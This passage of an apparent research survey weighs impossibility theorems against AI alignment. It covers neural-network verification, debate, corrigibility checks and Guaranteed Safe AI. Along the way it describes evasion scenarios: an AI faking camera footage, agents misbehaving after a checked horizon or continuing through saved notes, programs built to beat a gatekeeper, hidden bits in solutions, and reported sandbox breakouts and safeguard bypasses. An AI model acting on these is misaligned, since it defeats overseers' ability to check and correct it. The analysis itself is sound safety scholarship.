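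*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explicitly distinguishes undecidability from computational hardness. Language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision aren't Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. The relevant obstacle for them is that checking properties of networks is NP-hard. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, every fast verifier must wrongly certify some networks or fail to certify some good ones.

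Agarwal calls this a trilemma between soundness, completeness and speed, and adds a second theorem that is meant to hold even if NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. Her example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different results only for inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input in that range can't tell them apart. After *n* tests, there is always an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

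This proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. A verifier that reads the system's parameters can look up the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Developers have their networks' parameters, and the formal tools that Agarwal discusses use them. Her second theorem is thus a good reason not to treat finite testing as proof, but it doesn't limit formal verification. The trilemma for networks therefore depends on NP-hardness alone.

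She describes what a developer can achieve by giving up each of the three requirements:

- Without speed, exact solvers can be both sound and complete for simple properties of bounded networks. She considers them practical for components such as embedded controllers.
- Without completeness, a fast method can prove that a network behaves correctly on a limited set of inputs, although real inputs may fall outside that set.
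- Without soundness, developers can test a sample of inputs and estimate the risk of error. According to Agarwal, all current alignment evaluations are of this kind.

She illustrated the fast, sound method with a tiny network that had two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was required to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Her verifier computed an interval for each unit in turn, much as a program analyser does for each variable. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the permitted inputs but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the requirement somewhere. If so, the verifier was right not to certify the whole region, and this was not an example of incompleteness.

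Exact solvers instead divide the problem into cases. In the networks they usually handle, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Once we fix which units are at zero, the network is a linear function, which linear programming can check quickly. With 300 such units there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, but solvers can skip most of them because many units are always at zero or never at zero over a small region of inputs.

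In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete and tested their solver, Reluplex, on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Verifiers have since become much more powerful, and in 2022 the annual competition for them included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the number of weights is a poor measure of progress, because the verifiers only had to check limited changes to the pixels of particular images. The largest language models have at least hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody has a comparably simple definition of an acceptable response to every prompt.

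Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training a network against its own interval bounds keeps the bounds tight enough to certify more of its behaviour. Unlike the Astrée group, which could only refine its analyser, AI developers control both the verifier and the training.

### Systems built to be checked

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations with proven properties, and combining those operations only in ways that preserve the properties.

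The approach works easily for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a finite stack of layers does too. The approach is harder to apply to other properties, because acceptable parts can combine into an unacceptable whole. For example, two components that each add at most 10 units to a dose can together exceed a limit of 15.

The preprint version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also describes a filter. A judge program checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a default that the judge accepts. The filter doesn't require predicting what the model will do, so it avoids both the halting problem and the need to check all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical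 difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time may also accept a series of outputs that are harmful together.

The guarantee can fail when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent. Each call to the model still ends, but the loop may not, and a judge that waits for the final result may wait forever. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter or a similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine one by one.

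Bounded-loop programs show that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable only if the inputs are also limited. Gumbau Mezquita raises a related objection. A safety property of one fixed finite system is decidable, but Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every property whether it holds in all finite systems. This limit matters to someone who wants a guarantee for every possible configuration, but much less to a developer who has chosen one. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-modifying system may turn into any other configuration, but a developer can limit the modifications too.

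*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), another preprint, limits how long the agent runs instead of how it is designed. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch and creates only sub-agents that do the same. In Nayebi's design, every sub-agent inherits the original's safety objectives, but an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent built like HaltHarm.

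He then considers only the first *H* steps, where *H* grows at most polynomially with the size of the description of the agent and its environment. He shows that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is zero. If the agent and the environment are deterministic, this amounts to running them together for *H* steps.

The claim is too strong as stated for agents that behave randomly. Suppose an agent picks random values for the variables of a logical formula and resists shutdown only if they satisfy it. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no values satisfy the formula, so a fast way to check whether the probability is zero would solve an NP-complete problem. If the formula has 100 variables and one solution, the agent misbehaves in about one run in 10^30, and no realistic number of simulations would reveal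 it.

Simulation can quickly detect violations that aren't too rare. If an agent misbehaves in at least 1% of runs, 459 independent runs have at least a 99% chance of including a violation. Nayebi compares the method to current red-team evaluations, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour over thousands of tokens (word fragments). The result applies only to the simulated environment, which may differ from the one where the agent will work.

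An agent that behaves well for *H* steps and misbehaves afterwards also passes the check. A developer can prevent the later misbehavior by stopping every agent at step *H*, much as Melo and colleagues' counter would. But if the agent saves notes and a new copy continues from them, the run hasn't really ended, and the check has to cover the copy and the notes.

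## Weakening worst-case alignment problems

None of the undecidability arguments shows that worst-case alignment is impossible, but nobody has found a method that achieves it. Without an impossibility theorem, researchers don't know which requirement to give up, so they must first identify the obstacle. Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* describes his way of doing this.

### Proposals and failure stories

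Christiano alternates between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails, either because the AI system becomes misaligned or because it can't compete with systems trained less carefully. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if he doesn't know whether it would ever happen.

In his first example, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to take control of the cameras without any viewer noticing, and then shows fake footage that looks better than any real future.

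A later proposal has the AI use only models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, so that nothing in its model corresponds to the things people care about. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains itself. But the same problem could still arise with a less detailed model that was just as alien, so he went back to improving the method.

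If every method Christiano can think of fails, he examines the stories more closely. He may then add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and discard the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Partial synchrony is the same kind of assumption.

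If he still has no new method, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts such an account as a second "victory condition", because it would show what makes the problem hard and which further assumptions any working method needs. The FLP theorem similarly pointed designers of consensus protocols towards assumptions about timing.

Christiano compares his approach with the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone could learn a secret and only gradually developed definitions such as semantic security. He admits that most theorists leave this stage quickly. They can also specify every edge of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, whereas nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world.

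Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he couldn't tell a failure story. He was optimistic partly because he felt that deception by an AI is a strange failure that good design should prevent. One commenter objected that deception is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write down a scheme that avoids it. Christiano replied that a program for unzipping files may also let a malicious file take over the computer by default, but programmers should be able to prevent this regardless of how the compression works. His example shows that a default failure can be avoidable, but unlike with unzipping programs, nobody yet knows how to avoid it in AI.

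The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now also has an average-case goal. According to one ARC researcher, the center is looking for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights that are at least as accurate as sampling, on average over random networks of a given kind.

### Proofs that turn into algorithms

Christiano's method resembles the alternation between algorithms and impossibility proofs that Lynch recommends. In 1989 she gave an example from her own work. Several processes share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. They coordinate through one shared variable, which a process can read and change in a single step. Lynch, Michael Fischer and James Burns wanted to know how many different values the variable needs.

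The answer depends on what counts as fair. One requirement, bounded waiting, limits how many times other processes may go ahead of a waiting process. The three researchers proved that the shared variable then needs at least *n* + 1 values for *n* processes. Suppose process 1 is using the resource and the others arrive in order and wait. If the variable has the same value after process 8 arrives as it had after process 5 arrived, the first five processes can't detect the last three. The first five can then keep taking turns while processes 6 to 8 take no further step, which breaks the limit.

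A weaker requirement is that every waiting process eventually gets a turn. The argument then fails, because processes 6 to 8 must keep taking steps and may reveal their presence. Under a technical assumption, the researchers could prove only that *n*/2 values are necessary. They tried to raise this bound to *n*, since fair turns seemed impossible without enough values for every process to record its presence. Their proofs kept failing, but the way they failed suggested what features a working algorithm would need. An algorithm with those features worked and used only about *n*/2 values. Lynch calls it a "counterexample algorithm" because it was useful only for refuting the conjecture.

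This depended on precise definitions. Earlier papers had each solved a slightly different version of the problem. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard had to define fairness and progress before they could prove even that two processes need more than two values. Christiano calls his own problem statement "incredibly imprecise". A failure story can rule out one method or a family of similar ones, but a proof about all methods requires a precise problem. So far, researchers have stated only narrower problems precisely enough for such a proof, such as judging a debate or giving advice.

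### Debates with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI debater splits a claim into smaller claims and its opponent picks one to challenge. The debaters repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. For debate to work, an honest debater must be able to win, and Irving and his co-authors proved that it can if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

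An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so they know the argument has a flaw. But to find the false claim, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no fast method for that is known. It can only guess, so it will usually challenge a true claim and lose.

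*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into smaller ones, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims to continue with and has to say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it wins an amount proportional to the estimator's error, and otherwise it loses that amount.

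Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each, which is consistent with its view that the argument fails. The prover picks a claim, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

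An estimator can also use this tactic against a correct argument. If the argument has ten steps that must all hold, a dishonest estimator can claim that one step is wrong without saying which. It then rejects the whole argument, although its probability for each step is off by only 10 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore added an assumption called stability. A way of splitting a claim into parts is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the answer for each part changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*.

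An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 10, the highest possible value for ten claims. An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of the eight removes the majority. If we pick the two at random, each of the eight is overturned with probability 1/4 and the majority disappears for certain, so *ρ* is 4.

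Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average if its argument is stable and it can answer every smaller claim in it, where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim. Training then needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal from the reward. With 12 claims at each split and *d* = 5, that is about 1,000 debates if *ρ* is 4 and about 250,000 if *ρ* is 12. The larger number equals the number of small claims in the entire argument, so setting *ρ* high enough to accept every argument removes debate's advantage over checking every claim.

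The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on the extra computing power grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and about 69 billion for twelve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an estimator could work with less.

An unstable argument disadvantages only the prover, which may lose even when it is right. An honest estimator can still avoid losing to a wrong argument. The problem is worst for mathematical proofs, because every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for other claims.

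They also gave up the worst case in another way, since their guarantee covers only average rewards over a range of questions. A prover that gives a wrong answer to one question in a million loses almost no reward, even if that question is the one that matters. The guarantee also depends on training that finds a good estimator. Their proof shows only that such an estimator exists, because it constructs one by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has.

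A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. It still lists experiments with language models as future work. Earlier experiments tested simpler forms of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical study of stability.

### Advice that attackers can read

A chatbot may refuse to list ways of upsetting a colleague, but give the list to someone who claims to be the victim. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) asks whether better advice could instead help people defend themselves without helping attackers.

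They represent the conflict as a game in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose a defender can guard one of two buildings, and an attacker picks one to attack. If he attacks the building she left unguarded, she loses 4 if it is the first and 1 if it is the second. Otherwise she loses nothing. Her best strategy is to guard the first with probability 4/5, so that she loses 0.8 on average whichever building he attacks. His best strategy is to attack the first with probability 1/5, so that she loses 0.8 on average whichever building she guards.

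In large games, the attacker's and defender's best strategies are both hard to compute from scratch. But once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations. He can tell from her strategy which of her options she uses and which attacks do equally well against it. He then mixes those attacks so that all the options she uses give her the same result. For almost all games, these equations have exactly one solution.

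The theorem is that an AI adviser can't meet the following three conditions together, if the attacker can solve linear equations and any problem that the defender can:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice isn't enough for the attacker to compute his.
- No situational awareness: both sides receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

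The proof is that if the defender can always compute her strategy from public advice, the attacker can compute it too and then solve the equations for his own strategy.

Mattsson and colleagues also proved that any two of the conditions are compatible. An adviser can tell only the defender, publish her strategy, or stay silent, and each option violates just one condition. The proof assumes that the attacker can't always compute his strategy without help. This assumption rests on the conjecture that parallel computers can't enormously speed up some problems that have fast algorithms, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

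The theorem doesn't measure how much the advice harms the defender. In the guard example, she loses at most 0.8 on average if she follows it, whatever the attacker knows. His knowledge only stops him from making mistakes that would help her. The greater danger is to defenders who never received the advice or don't follow it.

Any two of the three conditions are compatible, so a developer can consider giving up each in turn. To give up the third, the developer has to find out who is asking. Some AI companies already restrict their newest models to selected organisations, and an AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would answer more easily than an attacker. But users lose some privacy this way, and an attacker can invent experiences or behave well until he gets the advice he wants. To give up maximal helpfulness, the developer could make the AI's advice only approximately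 right, which also makes the product worse for honest users. To give up the second condition, the developer has to accept that attackers get full help.

An adviser who knows facts that neither side knows can sometimes help the defender by publishing only some of them. Suppose four situations are equally likely. In two of them the defender wins if she knows the situation, and in the other two the attacker wins if he knows it. If the adviser always reveals the situation, each side wins half the time. If the adviser reveals only the situations that favour the defender, she wins both of those. In the other two, both sides have to guess and she wins half the time, so she wins three quarters of the time overall.

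Silence can reveal information too. In another example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. If she has no adviser, the attacker makes a minor attack and her payoff is 2. An adviser that wants to help her will say so whenever she is strong, which deters the attacker and raises her payoff to 3. But the attacker then infers from silence that she is weak and makes a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5. She would be better off if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing.

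### Agreement on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much *N* participants, some human and some AI, must communicate before they agree about *M* objectives, such as honesty and privacy. They agree when, for every objective, any two participants' expected scores are within *ε* of each other with high probability. This is already weaker than exact agreement, much as approximate agreement is weaker than consensus.

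The obstacle is the amount of communication. Nayebi proved that in some cases every protocol has to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

*M* *N*² log(1/*ε*).

This holds even if the participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lose a message. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and proposes that people agree on a short list of objectives or decide which take priority.

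His conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. A thousand objectives raise the bound only a thousandfold, which computers might handle easily. The communication needed becomes impractical only when the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if it grows with the number of possible states of the world. The bound also comes from cases constructed to be difficult, and people's objectives may be related in ways that require less communication.

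The number of states may be the more serious obstacle. Nayebi proved a higher bound for a class of protocols in which participants first settle on shared starting beliefs and no single message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly. It replaces log(1/*ε*) with *Dν* + log(1/*ε*), where *D* is the number of possible states and *ν* measures how far apart the participants' beliefs are at the start. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. Participants who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling also need about a million samples to notice a difference that shows up once in a million.

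Nayebi offers his design for corrigible agents, which he proposed to check over a limited number of steps, as an example of a short list of objectives. Shortening the list doesn't reduce the number of states, so he also proposes concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety. Under these proposals, developers get no assurance about the objectives and states they leave out. People would also have to agree on what to leave out, which is a collective choice of the kind Arrow studied.

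### Removing faults without finding them

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant faults that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement to detect such faults and shows that users can sometimes remove them anyway.

They started from a 1980s idea for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 85, we pick a random number, say 41, and have the program calculate 37 + 41 = 78 and 85 − 41 = 44, then add those two results to get 22. Each of the three calculations goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If we repeat this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right, and we don't need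 to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same trick doesn't work directly for a model whose inputs are points in a limited region, because subtracting a random point may lead outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues solved this for cases where the correct outputs lie close to a linear function. To get a prediction for one point, they pick two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The model is accurate on most of the region, so both of its outputs are probably good. Extending the straight line through these two outputs gives a prediction for the original point. They repeat this and take the median of the predictions, so a few bad outputs have little effect on the result.

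The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of times it queries the model doesn't depend on how many variables each input has. But it magnifies the model's errors. With 100 variables, the basic method guarantees predictions within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. An attacker can also still choose where the prediction falls within that 1-unit margin. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced both problems by assuming that the noise in the true labels is random, not malicious.

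With this method, users don't have to trust whoever trained the model, and they can check its average accuracy on a sample. But they have to assume that the correct outputs follow a simple pattern that the attacker can't influence. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. They regard these results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work for real models. No such pattern is known for a language model's correct responses.

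In 2024 Christiano and three colleagues studied a related game with the roles reversed. The attacker chooses both the correct function and the faulty model, but the defender has to respond correctly on a random input. The defender can inspect the model's code but has no independent source of correct labels. Christiano and his colleagues proved that defence is possible for some classes of functions and impossible for others.

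## Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Computer scientists and social choice theorists built useful systems despite their impossibility theorems, but AI developers may not be able to do the same with alignment. The earlier successes depended on conditions that may not hold for AI, such as having an exact statement of what the system had to do.

### Nobody has defined "aligned"

The rules of C define division by zero, and agreement between database servers can be defined in one sentence, but "aligned" has no agreed formal definition. Theorems about checking AI systems usually take one as given. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs from an AI assistant and decides which may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, the gatekeeper, like a bug finder, can eventually expose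 every violation but can't clear every safe program. Another rule requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. The gatekeeper can't even confirm every violation of this rule, because when one report is shorter than the other so far, the program may still add the missing words.

Pérez-Acle shows that instead of classifying every program, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Somebody still has to define which programs it must admit and which it must refuse. That is easy for "never deletes this file", but nobody has done it for "never deceives its developers".

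Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to bring such goals within reach of proof. Their approach has three components:

- A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

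Without a world model, one can prove only facts about a program's inputs and outputs, for example that it never recommends more than 10 milligrams of a drug. Proving that 10 milligrams won't hurt the patient would require a model of how the drug affects that patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. Level 3 is handwritten rules for limited properties, and level 7 is a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. They concede that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute for it may stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for the substitute (Goodhart's law). A developer could instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

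Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to mathematical models, not to the world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software had no internal bugs, but not that the lander would touch down safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather study possible threats directly.

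*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics by arguing that the model doesn't have to be exact. It may include impossible outcomes, as a static analyser's intervals do, as long as it includes every possible one. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. The reply proposes checking instead whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The check would also raise false alarms, rejecting some useful gene therapies.

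This answer works well for infection but less well for harm, since a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy crops. The reply's goal is also narrower than alignment. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. It also doesn't try to change an advanced AI system's goals.

Errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A proof covering *n* steps then guarantees safe behaviour in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

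Later work has made more progress on narrow properties than on broad ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of rules from ordinary language into formal language are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. So a developer may have a valid proof of the wrong rule. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the actions an AI agent can take, whatever the agent's goals. It excludes truthfulness and non-deception because checking those would require interpreting what the agent's output means.

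Dalrymple led a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has moved away from its machine-learning track and expanded its work on verification tools, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* attributes the change to AI agents now writing software much faster than anyone can verify it. Engineers in these two fields already know how to write many of the specifications they need. Success there would make computers safer, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can specify alignment.

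### A network can't be rewritten line by line

When the eBPF verifier rejects a correct program, the programmer can look for another way to write it. An algorithm, not a programmer, chose the numbers in a trained neural network by searching for ones that gave good results, and if a proof about the network fails, no particular number is the mistake.

But developers can change the training, as researchers did when they trained networks to have tight interval bounds. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model that predicts their environment together with a simpler symbolic version of that model that a verifier can analyse. This is mostly a research plan, though its components have worked separately. For example, researchers have trained world models for which they can measure the error introduced by simplification.

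Developers could also replace parts of a network with ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on extracting what a network has learned and turning it into formally verified programs. It notes that this would reduce what a system can do, and compares the AI to a physicist who can program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the method by which she recognises her mother. Programmers who use a total language accept a similar loss, though David Turner found from experience that he could still write most of his algorithms in one. Nobody knows yet how much of a language model's ability would remain after it was turned into verified programs.

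A third possibility is to leave the network alone and check its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A checker can therefore confirm that a move is legal even if no one understands why the network produced it. Checking outputs avoids the difficulty with rewriting wherever such rules exist, but the result again depends on the specification. For example, a checker that tests only whether moves are legal will approve a legal move that loses the game.

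### The system may attack the assumption

Partial synchrony is a reasonable assumption partly because messages are late by accident, and engineers can measure how often. But when an AI system searches for the plan with the highest score, the winning plan may be one that makes an assumption false. In Christiano's story about the cameras, the developers assume that the videos show what is happening, and the winning plan makes that assumption false.

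Good behaviour in ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the cases behind his theorems seldom arose, much as Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm decides almost all random Turing machines. But anyone who knows the gatekeeper's rulebook can construct such a case:

1. Write a program that searches for valid evidence that the rulebook permits this same program. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden operation.
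2. If the rulebook permitted the program, the program would find the evidence and break the rule. A sound rulebook therefore can't permit it.
3. So the search never succeeds, and the program never does anything forbidden. It is safe, but the rulebook can't certify it.

The program has to contain the rulebook and is only slightly longer than it. A sound gatekeeper loses nothing important by rejecting this program, since the program is useless. A gatekeeper that only tests each program for a limited time is vulnerable, because an attacker's program can wait until the test is over.

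People have also exploited this weakness in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Formal proofs don't remove the problem if an attacker can target their assumptions. The guarantee in *Containment Verification* holds only if all the agent's actions on the outside world pass through one verified interface, and it doesn't cover hardware or operating system faults. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations that were meant to have no internet connection.

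Cryptographers and designers of Byzantine protocols would answer that they have always planned for intelligent opponents. They assume limits on what an attacker can do, such as how many servers it controls, how much computing power it has, or whether it can see the result of a coin flip in advance, but they don't assume that it will behave well or overlook a strategy. A protocol that tolerates fewer than *n*/3 faulty processes works whatever false messages those processes send, so a cleverer attacker gains nothing as long as the limit holds.

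Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, applies this to infrastructure in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He wants engineers to define a class of adversaries and design software and hardware that no adversary in that class can break. Like CSER, he thinks the halting problem does not prevent engineers from designing systems that can be verified.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests limiting the AI system itself. A system might hide something dangerous in a correct solution by choosing among many correct ones. If the developers require a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the system can either give that solution or withhold it, and this choice can carry one bit. But many problems have more than one good solution. With 1,024 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry ten bits, so the developers would have to limit the choice and accept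 a weaker guarantee.

Alignment differs because it is harder to justify assuming limits on what the opponent can do, not because the opponent is intelligent. It may be reasonable to assume that fewer than a third of servers are faulty if unrelated organisations run them, but copies of one AI model may all fail in the same way. A commenter also objected to Omohundro that it is easier to prove a program safe from attack than to prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the database too.

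### Stopping may not be safe

Paxos servers that can't agree can wait, because a delay does much less damage than selling a seat twice. AI systems often have a similar fallback. A chatbot can refuse a request, and a developer can shut down a system or, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, let it run only for a fixed period unless it passes a new check.

Switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be unsafe, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller with a simple one. The verifier only checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still take over and avoid an accident, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always drive safely.

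Suppose a car is travelling at a constant 20 metres per second towards a fixed obstacle, and its backup controller can only brake, which takes 40 metres. In two steps of a tenth of a second each, the car covers 4 metres. The advanced controller may therefore continue while the obstacle is more than 44 metres away, after which the backup takes over. This check works however complicated the advanced controller is.

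The design needs a safe state, a backup that can reach it, and a model good enough to show when the backup can still do so. Many tasks have no obvious safe state halfway through. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* studied agents that carry out transactions and found that blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

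Shutdown also works as a fallback only if the AI system can't prevent it. Resistance to correction is one of the failures that worst-case alignment has to rule out, so a developer can't assume that shutdown will work. The switch and the backup have to be outside the system's control, which again depends on assumptions that the system might try to make false.

A developer who waits may also lose business to one who doesn't, which is why Christiano rejects methods that make AI systems uncompetitive. *My research methodology* gives the example of a model that makes valuable predictions nobody can check directly, such as what code is running on a distant computer. Developers fall behind if they refuse to rely on these predictions, but if they do rely on them, they may carry out a plan that deceives them.

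Dalrymple and colleagues answer this in two ways. First, verification might come to take little work, because developers could reuse the same specification and verification tools for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat their tests every time. Second, proofs might help competitors agree to wait, much as inspections helped make nuclear treaties possible. Dickson doubts that anyone could tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The reply to him relies on cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help only if rivals trusted the hardware.

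### There may be no second try

Engineers have usually learned what their assumptions left out by watching systems fail. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The collapses killed people, but engineers could still study them afterwards, which might not be possible after a worst-case alignment failure.

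Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues that developers would have to succeed on their first critical try, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would kill everyone. He says he isn't claiming that anything is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work.

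The history of impossibility theorems therefore does little to answer Yudkowsky. It suggests that a way around the problem may exist, which he already accepts, but he doubts that anyone will find it in time. Earlier responses varied widely in speed. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer published their work on partial synchrony three years after the FLP theorem, but half a century passed between Rice's theorem and Astrée's proof about the Airbus A340, and 19 years between the impossibility result on ideal obfuscation and an obfuscator based on well-studied assumptions.

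Developers can still learn from failures in weaker AI systems, which do limited damage, and can try to provoke dangerous behaviour early under controlled conditions. Yudkowsky replies that some problems may first appear in systems that are already capable enough to be dangerous. For example, only a fairly capable system can mislead its developers by behaving well during training. How much this matters depends on how gradually such problems appear, which nobody knows in advance.

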